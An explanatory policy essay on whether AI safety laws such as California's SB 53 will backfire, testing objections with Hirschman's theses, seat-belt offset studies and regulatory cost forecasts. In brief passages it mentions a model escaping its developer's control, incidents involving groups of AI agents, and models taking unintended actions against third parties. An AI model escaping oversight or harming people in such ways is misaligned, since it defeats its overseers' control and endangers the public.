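# Will AI safety regulation backfire? How to test the main objections against the evidence

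## The three forms of objection and the AI rules they are aimed at

AI safety regulation requires companies that build advanced AI to guard against serious harm from their systems. Most of it is new. California enacted the first American statute of this kind in September 2025, New York and Illinois followed, the European Union has its own rules for general-purpose models, and members of the US Congress have proposed several bills. Some opponents reject the aim of these laws. Others accept it but predict that the laws will defeat themselves because developers will leave, small firms will go under, or nobody will be able to enforce the rules. A backfire objection is an argument that a rule will fail through its own effects, whatever the merit of its aim.

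Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from a Washington policy group, reports a familiar objection to the state's law: critics argued that its requirements could unduly burden AI developers and so inhibit innovation. This objection can be read in three ways. Slower innovation might make AI more dangerous than it would have been without the law, by leaving developers with less money and time for safety research or by shifting the work to less careful companies. The law might leave the danger unchanged, because someone outside its reach would release the same models on much the same schedule. Or the law might reduce the danger, but by less than enough to justify the lost benefits, such as medicines found late and businesses never started. Evidence for one reading can count against another. If developers released fewer models after the law took effect, that would support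 the worry about lost benefits and undercut the idea that the law changes nothing.

Speakers often combine several of these worries. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* urges Congress to stop states from adopting European-style technology regulation, and says that geopolitical competitiveness, national security, economic growth, small business innovation and human flourishing are at stake. Those are five different outcomes, and each needs its own explanation of how a statute would cause the loss.

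### Hirschman's three theses

The economist Albert Hirschman named the three readings. His lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), which grew into the book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), examined the opposition to three advances: equal civil rights at the time of the French Revolution, the widening of the vote in the nineteenth century, and the welfare state in the twentieth. He kept finding the same few arguments. His explanation was that when the public already approves of a goal, opponents gain little by attacking it. They do better to endorse it, "sincerely or otherwise", and then argue that the particular measure is ill-conceived. AI safety fits that description well, since hardly anyone campaigns against the goal itself.

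The perversity thesis holds that a reform will worsen the very condition it targets. Hirschman's fullest example is the English Poor Laws, which gave public relief to people who could not support themselves. Critics from Defoe to Malthus and Tocqueville argued that relief rewarded idleness and therefore produced poverty. In 1834 Parliament acted on this argument and made the workhouse the only form of assistance, under conditions harsh enough to keep people from applying. Riots followed, Dickens wrote *Oliver Twist*, and Disraeli said the Act announced to the world that in England poverty was a crime. According to Hirschman, the Act did such visible harm that the perversity argument was discredited for a long time. It came back in the United States, most bluntly in Charles Murray's *Losing Ground* (1984).

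The futility thesis is that a reform will not change underlying conditions. The classic example is Tocqueville's history of the French Revolution. Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, reads it as an argument that a seemingly epochal change was fairly modest. Tocqueville thought the monarchy had already built much of the centralized state for which the revolutionaries took credit.

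According to the jeopardy thesis, a reform may work but will endanger something else of value, typically an earlier achievement. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1939 that the welfare state threatens freedom because a government with the exclusive power to provide certain services must coerce individuals at its own discretion. Sunstein also quotes the French psychologist Gustave Le Bon, whose version is closer to present arguments about technology. Le Bon wrote in the 1890s that if democracies had held the power they had in his day when the mechanical loom, the steam engine and the railway arrived, those inventions would have been impossible, or would have come only with revolutions and massacres.

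Applied to a single rule, the perversity thesis is that the rule will worsen the problem it targets, the futility thesis is that it will leave the problem unchanged, and the jeopardy thesis is that it may work but will damage something else of value. Hirschman observed that it is hard to argue both that a reform will be sharply counterproductive and that it will have no effect, so different critics generally make the perversity and futility arguments. A critic who predicts both that developers will ignore an AI law and that it will wreck their safety work has to explain which developers each prediction applies to. Futility and jeopardy are compatible, because a rule can achieve nothing and still damage something else. A jeopardy claim in this broad sense normally requires a subjective comparison of very different benefits and harms, and Hirschman thought this made it less convincing than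 the simple claim that a reform will fail outright. He found it more compelling in the special form for which he reserved the name jeopardy, where critics say that a new reform endangers an older, prized one, because the comparison is then between two kinds of progress.

### How often do reforms really backfire?

Hirschman stressed equally that opponents of reform constantly appeal to perverse effects and that such effects are much less common than these appeals suggest. One of his reasons was that analysts feel clever when they conclude that everyone else's good intentions lead to disaster, and this pleasure can make an argument appealing whether or not it is true. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't establish whether any given reform will backfire.

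His better reasons concern the different ways a reform can turn out. Some unintended consequences are welcome, and people overlook them because they create no problem to solve. Some policies have hardly any unintended consequences; for example, nobody blinds themselves in one eye to qualify for a disability pension. And when people's reactions do reduce a policy's benefit, as when drivers wearing seat belts become careless, some of the benefit typically remains. Devaluing a currency to improve the trade balance also raises prices, which reduces the improvement but seldom cancels it.

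Hirschman had also checked one case himself, Colombia's Law 200 of 1936, a land reform meant to turn tenants into owners. According to most local accounts, it did the reverse, because landowners responded by evicting tenants. Hirschman distrusted how automatically historians and politicians of both left and right repeated this, so he went through the record and concluded that the law had accomplished a variety of useful things.

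Still, he granted that perverse effects "do show up here and there", and his argument that they are rare depends on how policy is made. Lawmakers tend to notice and correct a perverse tendency, he wrote, to the extent that policymaking is repetitive and incremental, so that past experience informs new decisions. Parts of AI law meet this condition. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues point out in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that SB 53, for instance, instructs the California Department of Technology to recommend updates every year. But a rule against rare catastrophes gives lawmakers few outcomes to learn from, so they might discover a perverse effect only after it has done harm.

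Naming an argument's form does not refute it. Hirschman said in the lecture that he was not disputing the substance of the arguments he had collected. In the book he went somewhat further and hoped that their repetition would establish "some presumption" that such reasoning is frequently faulty. That presumption is weaker than it looks, because two centuries of warnings that reforms will backfire show that people like giving such warnings, but Hirschman chose his cases for their rhetoric and did not count how often the warnings were right.

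### The reformers' matching errors

The 1991 book also examines reformers' arguments, which mirror those of their opponents. The perversity thesis is that acting will bring disaster, and its counterpart, the imminent-danger thesis, is that disaster is certain unless we act at once. The counterpart of the jeopardy thesis is the synergy illusion, the belief that all good reforms support one another and never compete. The counterpart of the futility thesis, which holds that the underlying structures cannot be changed, is the belief that history is on one's side, so the reform is coming anyway and resistance is pointless.

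Supporters of AI rules are vulnerable to all of these. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations cited a summer of incidents involving groups of AI agents and several whistleblowers' accounts. They concluded that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", and that Congress must let the government set binding standards and require independent audits. The incidents give this alarm a better basis than many that Hirschman had in mind. They are evidence that companies' own controls sometimes fail, but much weaker evidence that a particular federal standard would have prevented the failures, and the danger of doing nothing does not show that a given measure is safe.

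The synergy illusion is harder to spot, because reforms sometimes do fit together. Dunne (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois statutes as a set that appears intentionally coordinated, with each adding a layer to the others. That may be right, but the same few safety staff could also have to write three sets of reports, and we will know which effect is larger only after developers have experience complying with the statutes. Supporters who appeal to history, telling developers to stop resisting because strict regulation is inevitable, have given no reason to think the regulation will work.

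Hirschman himself argued that action and inaction both carry risks, and that nobody can know the harm from either with certainty. He advised people to examine and guard against both kinds of risk as far as possible.

### Objections with and without evidence

Thirty years after the book, two sides in a dispute over "nudges" argued about who was using the rhetoric Hirschman had criticized. A nudge is a policy that steers people while leaving them free to choose, such as a reminder, a warning label or automatic enrollment in a pension plan. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor and co-author of the book that made the idea popular, held that critics of nudges were repeating the old theses, often without evidence. But he acknowledged that some nudges have no measurable effect and that a few produce the opposite of the intended result. He described one perversity claim that is specific enough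 to check. Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes argued that automatic enrollment can lower total retirement saving, because a default contribution of 3 percent leads people to save less than they would have chosen on their own. Sunstein proposed testing such claims one by one.

He also warned that critics often call effects "futile" when they are merely small relative to the problem. An anti-smoking measure that prevented 1,000 deaths a year would barely reduce the American toll of about 480,000, yet it would be worth about $10 billion a year at the $10 million he assumes for a statistical life. In the AI debate, Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, says that the "AI application genie is already out of the bottle" and that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing those of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.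 This means that rules for frontier developers are insufficient, which can sound like a claim that they are futile, but insufficient rules can still do a lot of good.

Sunstein mainly criticized the behavioral scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who had argued that nudges achieve little and, worse, draw support away from deeper changes such as taxes and mandates. Sunstein called this the argument from distraction and found the evidence for it extraordinarily weak. Even if a survey shows that people favor a carbon tax less when they are also offered a nudge, it doesn't show that any country went without a carbon tax for that reason. No controlled trial will settle the matter, because history can't be rerun.

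Chater and Loewenstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction, extended*, replied that their charges of futility and perversity came directly from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials. They wrote that pointing out that a policy does not work or backfires "is not reactionary when it is true", and that keeping quiet about it is wishful thinking. They are right about that, but the meta-analyses support only part of their case. The meta-analyses measure how nudges affect behavior, and the two sides roughly agree on this, since Sunstein accepts that many effects are modest. For the larger claim, that nudges crowd out stronger reform, Chater and Loewenstein rely on a few experiments and on the fact that industries facing regulation spend heavily on campaigns about individual responsibility. That spending suggests the industries believe such campaigns help them avoid regulation, but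 whether they are correct is still open.

Supporters of AI rules have raised a similar backfire objection. In June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives released a draft bill that would have overridden, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, the president of ARI, who said that the bill would turn the floor under state legislation into "a federal ceiling". This objection is easier to check because the displacement of state law was in the text of the draft and doesn't depend on a theory about public attention.

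### What the AI rules require

Critics aimed many of the best-known objections at California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against mass-casualty harms, keep the ability to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology industry association CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broadly written and not appropriately risk-based. Newsom also raised a backfire objection in his veto message, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

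SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, and which took effect in January 2026, requires less. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, for example by helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and the law protects employees who raise safety concerns. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation. As Kumayama and colleagues note,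 the law creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter than California's SB 53. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, with amendments that bring it closer to the California statute, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026). Like SB 53, it requires published frameworks and incident reports; it also creates an oversight office. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, goes further in requiring an independent third party to audit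 developers' safety practices, a duty that Dunne found in no other American jurisdiction. Morrison Foerster's July 2026 alert on the Illinois law puts the first of these annual audits in 2028. All three states let a developer meet certain duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, as the firm's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains.

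CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most ambitious state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice had become law. An objection that was reasonable against SB 1047 may therefore be weak against SB 53. Some writers who are wary of heavy regulation accept the lighter model. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

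The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates AI as a product and treats general-purpose AI as a special case, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* notes. Since August 2025, companies that put general-purpose models on the European market have had to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test those models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

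Congress has passed nothing comparable. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The June draft imposed duties similar to those in the state laws, requiring developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks, but its penalties ran up to $1 million per day. The proposals have since become tougher. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were under discussion in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft,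 would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, separately from the bills, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have made a voluntary agreement with the White House to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. They have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The agreement will make the statutes harder to judge later, because a company that hires an auditor this winter may do so before any state law requires it.

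## Stating an objection so that it can be tested

Suppose a critic of SB 53 says that its reporting rule will make companies hide their problems. The objection is plausible, but as stated, nobody could say what evidence would count against it. The critic can make it testable by specifying six things, in this order.

1. The provision. Here it is the duty to report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days. A statute contains many duties, and one can backfire while the rest work. A critic who skips this step ends up objecting to the whole law, and may go on objecting after lawmakers have repealed the part that caused the trouble.
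2. The predicted outcome, in terms that someone could measure. The critic presumably expects more serious incidents. More *reported* incidents would be a poor measure, because a reporting duty should increase reports even if it makes AI safer. If the critic leaves the outcome vague, the law's success can look like its failure.
3. The people whose behavior would produce the outcome. Perhaps managers will tell engineers to investigate less, so that there is less to report. Researchers can then look for the behavior itself, and they may find it long before any change in the number of incidents. Without this step, a rise in incidents would give them no reason to blame the law rather than something else.
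4. The counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the rule. AI systems are becoming more capable and more widely used, so incidents may increase under any law, and a simple before-and-after comparison would blame the law for the whole increase. A law can also get undeserved credit, as it might for the audits that companies have already promised the White House.
5. The size of the effect, say at least 10 percent more serious incidents than without the duty. If the critic gives no number, a trivial effect confirms the objection as well as a disastrous one does.
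6. The date by which the effect should show. Without one, the critic can always reply that the harm is still to come.

Rules against rare catastrophes are hard to test this way, because several years might pass without a catastrophe of the kind SB 53 targets, whether or not the law existed. The two sides then have to agree on a measure that should change sooner, such as the hours staff spend on testing or the number of flaws they find before release, and accept that it is weaker evidence.

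### The offset share

Many backfire objections are about how people react to a rule. The offset share is the fraction of a rule's direct benefit that these reactions cancel. If D is the number of harms the rule would prevent if nobody changed their behavior in response, and R is the number of harms the reactions cause, the offset share is R/D. The rule then prevents D − R harms overall. For example, if a rule would prevent 100 harms without any reactions, and the reactions cause 30, the offset share is 0.3 and the rule prevents 70 harms overall.

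If the reactions cause 100 harms, the offset share is 1 and the rule is futile. If they cause 130, the share is 1.3 and the rule is perverse, since 30 more harms occur than without the rule. The share can also be negative, because people sometimes react in ways that add to the benefit. A chapter on driver behavior at Science Serving Society uses the neutral term "human behavior feedback" instead of "risk compensation" because the reactions that researchers have observed vary so widely.

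A rule can also be futile without any offset. If every company ignores it, D is zero and there is no benefit to cancel. So someone who claims a rule will be futile should say whether it will have no direct effect or whether people's reactions will undo that effect, because the two claims need different evidence.

The offset share isn't enough to test a jeopardy claim, because it measures only the kind of harm that the rule targets. The rule that prevents 70 harms might also delay a useful medicine, a loss that the offset share doesn't include. The jeopardy claim could therefore be true even if the offset share were zero. Testing it requires applying the same six steps separately to the predicted loss, then judging how to weigh that loss against the 70 harms prevented.

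### Peltzman's study of car safety

The best-known dispute about offsets began with cars. In the 1960s the US government required carmakers to install safety devices. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) lists padded dashboards, dual brakes, a seat belt for everyone in the car, windshields that are hard to penetrate and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without them. But in a 1975 article, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced highway deaths.

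The engineers had assumed people would drive as before. Peltzman thought drivers trade safety against what he called "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and so on, and that a safer car lets them have more intensity for the same risk. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a textbook chapter, works through a simple model of this. A driver chooses an accident risk x, between 0 and 1, and gets a driving intensity of Sx, where S is the quality of the car's safety features. In the simplest case her satisfaction is (1 − x) × Sx, so she likes intensity and dislikes risk. This is largest at x = ½ whatever the value of S. When S doubles from 1 to 2, the engineer expects her risk to fall from 50 to 25 percent, but she drives twice as intensively and her risk stays at 50 percent, so the offset share is exactly 1.

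That result depends on the formula for her satisfaction. A driver with other preferences would keep some of the improvement as lower risk. The model therefore gives a reason why an offset might occur, but its size can only be determined from data.

In a Chicago Booth Review interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman said he asked his research assistant to estimate statistically what the death rate would have been without the regulation, so that they could compare it with the actual rate. They found no benefit. Accidents had become less harmful but more frequent, and Peltzman's article called the offsets "virtually complete". Its data over time suggested that the safety devices had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths, though its comparisons across places did not show this. His companion study, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), was more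 cautious and called the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

As Sunstein points out, Peltzman's finding was one of futility, not perversity, although people often cite him to show that safety rules cause deaths. Peltzman attributed only part of the gap between the engineers' 20 percent and his own zero to worse driving. He also allowed for the safety that car buyers would have demanded without regulation. If many of them would have paid for seat belts anyway, the rule itself added less safety, and a smaller increase in reckless driving would have cancelled it.

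Other researchers soon challenged Peltzman's counterfactual. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations for the trend over time and judged them too unstable to predict anything, a serious problem for a study that relied on a predicted death rate. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behavior, but the direct effects of the devices appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. Peltzman said in the Chicago Booth interview that he would ask an undergraduate who handed in the research today to redo it. He added that his critics accept the basic theory and that the debate continues over the size of the response.

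### Laws that require people to wear seat belts

Later research mostly concerns a different provision, the requirement that people wear the belts that carmakers had been installing for years. New York passed the first such state law in December 1984, and other states followed. Cohen and Einav (2003) studied the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997 in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*.

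Simply comparing places with more and less belt use is misleading, because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. In the raw data, places with more belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars, and some earlier researchers took this as evidence of careless driving. Cohen and Einav instead compared each state with itself over time and used only the changes in belt use that the laws produced. States passed their laws at different times, mostly for political and administrative reasons, so the timing was unlikely to reflect how dangerous the roads were becoming.

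Cohen and Einav also analyzed deaths inside and outside cars separately. A seat belt protects the person wearing it, but it can affect a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist only by changing how people drive. If belts made drivers careless, deaths outside cars should have risen. They found that belt use significantly reduced deaths among people in cars and had no significant effect on deaths among everyone else.

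Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised belt use by about 22 percentage points, and weaker laws raised it by about half as much. Each percentage point of added belt use saved about 136 lives a year. Cohen and Einav calculated that raising national belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, far fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536. They traced the difference to the way the government had measured belt use. Even if careless driving explained the whole difference, the offset share would be between about 0.46 and 0.73, and belts would still save many lives.

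In one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, however, stricter laws went with about 8 percent more deaths outside cars and 6 percent fewer inside. They suspected that some unexplained cause other than belt use was responsible, since the increase disappeared in another version. If the increase was real, strict laws nationwide would have caused roughly 400 deaths a year and prevented roughly 2,100, since about 5,000 people a year died outside cars and 35,000 inside. That is an offset share of about 0.2, or somewhat more if careless driving also killed people in cars who would otherwise have lived.

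*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data. It found that the stricter laws reduced deaths in cars by 5 to 9 percent. Most estimates showed no effect on deaths outside cars, but several that gave more weight to more populous states showed an increase after states moved from weaker to stricter enforcement. So a partial offset is still possible, but a full one looks very unlikely.

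Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, give behavior a larger role. Crash tests and studies of police accident reports suggest that seat belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60 percent, while studies of whole states suggest about 10 percent. Maheshri and Winston argue that the higher figures are inflated because studies of crashes alone can't show how belts affect the chance of crashing. This is a good reason to distrust the higher figures, but it doesn't establish that belts make people drive badly. Cautious people may be more likely to wear belts, and Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that the studies estimate different quantities. One of the whole-state studies they trust, by Cohen and Einav, found no significant change in driving.

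Other devices may have had much larger offsets. Maheshri and Winston report that riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes in an earlier study (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering 2006). An offset share estimated for one safety rule may be a poor guide to another, which is one more reason to name the provision.

Maheshri and Winston also make a jeopardy claim. They argue that between 1985 and 1995 states adopted belt laws too early, because for many drivers the time and bother of buckling up outweighed the benefit. They cite a 1984 Gallup poll in which nearly two-thirds of the public opposed such laws. The number of lives saved cannot refute this claim, but supporting it requires an estimate of how much weight drivers gave to the bother, which the poll doesn't provide.

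### What opponents predicted about SB 1047

In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress collected opponents' statements about California's vetoed bill. The table sorts seven of them, including one of the group's own.

| Speaker | Prediction | Form |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance | The bill will hold back safety and security as well as economic growth | Perversity (safety) and jeopardy (growth) |
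| Foundation for American Innovation | Vague enforcement could cost America its lead in AI | Jeopardy |
| Jeremy Howard, co-founder of Answer.AI | Undue burdens could weaken California's leadership in AI | Jeopardy |
| Coalition letter from the American Consumer Institute and others | Research will slow, and with it science, medicine and growth | Jeopardy |
| Freedom with AI | Big companies with closed models will capture the regulator, at the expense of open source | Jeopardy |
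| Chamber of Progress | The threat of perjury charges will drive developers out of California | Jeopardy as stated; futility if the same models escape the rule |
| Will Rinehart, American Enterprise Institute | Broad mandates can have "distorting effects" on the industry | Too vague to classify |

Most of these are jeopardy claims, and none is a plain futility claim. Outside the collection, OpenAI also predicted, in its letter opposing the bill, that people would leave the state, and Governor Newsom made a perversity claim when he warned about a false sense of security. Some other objections that Chamber of Progress lists are not about backfiring. For example, it argues that the bill may violate the First Amendment, which could be true even if the bill would have worked as its supporters hoped.

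The AI Alliance said that SB 1047 would "lower access to the field's cutting edge", and so contradict its own purpose. A testable version might go as follows. Because the bill makes developers responsible for modified copies of their models, companies that would have published the trained parameters of their largest models will keep those parameters private. Outside researchers will therefore find fewer flaws, and within three years of the law taking effect, serious incidents involving the models it covers will be at least 10 percent more common than they would have been without it. These numbers are illustrative, and the AI Alliance would have to supply its own. To help estimate the incident rate without the law, researchers could look at models slightly too small for it to cover.

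This version of the claim can fail at several points. It would fail if companies kept publishing their models. It would also fail if they stopped but incidents did not increase. The AI Alliance could then still object to the loss to open research, but that would be a jeopardy claim.

Chamber of Progress's prediction is easier to restate: because developers must certify their models' safety under penalty of perjury, at least a fifth of the companies that train covered models in California will move their headquarters or research staff out of the state within two years, beyond those that would have left anyway. Departures among similar software companies that the bill doesn't cover would give a rough estimate of how many would have left anyway. This version would test whether developers leave and take their tax revenue with them, as the group warned. To make it a futility claim, the group would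 also have to show that the law stops applying to companies once they move. Naming the provision matters here too, because amendments removed the perjury penalty in August 2024, before the legislature passed the bill.

Chamber of Progress quotes Rinehart's warning that broad mandates "can reverberate back into the industry with distorting effects". Nobody could test this sentence without guessing what he meant. He doesn't say in it which mandate he means, what it would distort, who would respond or how much, and "can" is consistent with no effect at all. He may have been more specific elsewhere in his article.

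### Common faults

Even a critic who states an objection well can switch to a different one when challenged. Suppose a critic predicts that developers will escape the rule by leaving California, and a supporter shows that they stayed. The critic then replies that they now release fewer products. This may be true, but it replaces a futility claim with a jeopardy claim, which needs its own number, date and evidence. The AI Alliance's statement makes this switch easy because it predicts damage to innovation, safety and growth all at once.

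Critics also go wrong by comparing a rule with an ideal. According to the Fraser Institute, economists of the UCLA school called a version of this mistake the "Nirvana approach". They objected when people called for government intervention just because a market was imperfect, and they wanted proof that the intervention would do better. People who reject a rule because it leaves some harm in place should likewise have to show that the alternative would be better. LibreTexts notes that American traffic deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.17 in 2017, but says they should have fallen much further given how much safer cars had become. This compares the actual death rate with the rate in a world where safer cars don't change how anyone drives. To judge the safety features, we would need to know how many people would have died without them. Supporters of a rule make the same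 mistake when they compare today's world with one in which every company fully obeys the rule.

It is also a mistake to assume that any offset cancels a rule's whole benefit. In the Chicago Booth interview, Peltzman said that every regulation will provoke offsetting behavior. If he is right, an objection to a particular rule must rest on the size of the reaction. The Fraser Institute describes a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison of NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, after it required drivers to wear head and neck restraints. Accidents per race went up, but serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared.

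## Choosing comparison cases and weighing past predictions

NASCAR's neck restraints are evidence that a safety rule can improve safety even when people change their behavior in response, but they aren't evidence about whether AI developers would leave California. A past case is relevant to an AI rule to the extent that the people it affected could respond in the same ways as those affected by the AI rule, and about as easily. That depends mostly on five features.

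How easily the regulated activity can move matters most when critics predict that developers will leave. A software company can move staff and rent computers elsewhere, whereas a power plant has to stay where it is. The number of companies affects enforcement, since inspectors can watch a handful more closely than thousands, although each of a handful also has more influence over the inspectors. How easily a product can be copied affects whether a rule can still control it after release. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy of an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, whereas making a car without seat belts takes a factory. Fixed compliance costs, which stay about the same however much a company sells, are a greater burden on small companies. Finally, a rule may require companies to disclose information, meet a standard, or get approval before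 they sell. Approval can delay a product for years and disclosure rarely does, so the history of drug approval is much more relevant to the MONITOR Act than to SB 53.

| | SB 53 | Acid rain program | Seat belts in new cars | Pesticide registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the activity move? | Partly | No | Yes, but imports must comply too | Yes, but imports must comply too |
| Parties | A few large developers | About 3,200 generating units | Carmakers | Manufacturers, plus many farms |
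| Copying the product | Nearly free for open-weight models | Needs a power plant | Needs a factory | Needs a chemical plant |
| Fixed compliance costs | Probably most of the total | High for some methods, low for others | Small next to the cost per car | High, because of toxicity studies |
| Kind of rule | Mainly disclosure | Standard | Standard | Approval |

None of these cases matches SB 53 on every feature, but a case only needs to match on the features that the objection depends on. The acid rain program is useless for predicting whether developers will move, but it helps us judge forecasts of compliance costs. A mismatch can even strengthen a comparison. If an activity that moves more easily than AI development stayed under a strict rule, that would be good evidence that AI developers will stay too.

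### How accurate were earlier cost forecasts?

Many objections to AI rules start from a forecast that compliance will be expensive. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared regulators' cost forecasts with actual costs for 28 rules, mostly from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The agencies overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3.

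The working paper behind the article, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, gives details for an earlier set of 25 rules. The three economists consulted more than 50 experts to find rules with both an agency forecast and a reasonably detailed later study, usually by an independent researcher. They called a forecast accurate if the later figure fell within its stated error range or within 25 percent of it. By that standard the agencies had overestimated total cost for 12 rules, got it about right for 5 and underestimated it for 2. The evidence on the other 6 was too thin to tell. (The paper's abstract gives 6 underestimates, but in the results that is the number for cost per unit of pollution removed.)

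A rule's total cost depends on how much pollution companies remove as well as on the cost of removing each unit, so these counts are weaker evidence than often assumed that regulation is cheaper than people fear. Suppose an agency expects factories to remove 100 tons at $10 a ton, and they remove only 50. The rule costs half as much as predicted and does half as much good. For 6 of the 12 rules whose total cost the agencies overestimated, they had also overestimated the reduction in pollution or exposure. Companies spent far less than OSHA expected on its 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because many didn't fully comply. EPA overestimated the cost per unit for 3 rules, underestimated it for 4 and was about right for 4, and OSHA's errors were similarly balanced. A rule that cost less than predicted may therefore be evidence for the futility claim, since companies may have spent less by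 removing less pollution.

Some of the savings were real. One estimate in the 1970s was that a strict limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. After the government set the limit, farmers found ways to reduce contamination and had to destroy three. The direct cost of OSHA's vinyl chloride standard was 20 to 25 percent of the forecast, partly because a new production process came onto the market within a year. Forecasters can seldom count on future inventions. They were especially likely to overestimate costs when a rule used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, and left companies to find the cheapest way to comply.

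Opposition to a rule can help make its costs lower than forecast. Harrington and colleagues point out that when industry protests delay a rule, companies gain time to find cheaper methods. The original forecast might have been nearly right if the rule had taken effect at once. AI developers had only about three months after SB 53 was signed before it took effect.

Some cost forecasts were also too low. EPA correctly predicted which substitutes farmers would use after it banned the pesticide aldicarb, but those substitutes worked much less well than it expected, and it later allowed aldicarb again in some places. The requirement for a third brake light on cars cost about twice the forecast, though the study left it out because it is not an environmental or workplace rule.

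The study counts direct spending on compliance, so it also leaves out the costs that critics of AI rules stress most, such as discouraged investment and innovations that companies never make. Estimates of less visible costs, such as disrupted production and managers' time, have varied widely. One study of the steel industry found that a dollar of reported spending on pollution control could be associated with as much as $12 in total costs. Another, covering 11 industries, put the figure at 80 cents, which would mean that companies saved money elsewhere. Even an accurate forecast of SB 53's paperwork costs would therefore be weak evidence about its effect on innovation.

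The study also did not assess the accuracy of industry's own forecasts. An older comparison by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett found that industry overestimated capital costs by somewhat more than EPA did. This is weak evidence because it relied on data for whole sectors, but it gives some reason to discount a company's forecast more than an agency's.

Later reviews have mostly confirmed that cost forecasts tend to be too high, but the evidence on benefits is more mixed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, summarizes retrospective reviews by the research group Resources for the Future that covered 22 rules or parts of rules. Regulators had overestimated the benefits of 10 by at least 25 percent, underestimated those of 6 and been about right on the other 6. Cato concludes that regulators generally estimate poorly. That is fair, but six of the errors were underestimates,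 so it doesn't follow that a new rule's benefits are probably exaggerated.

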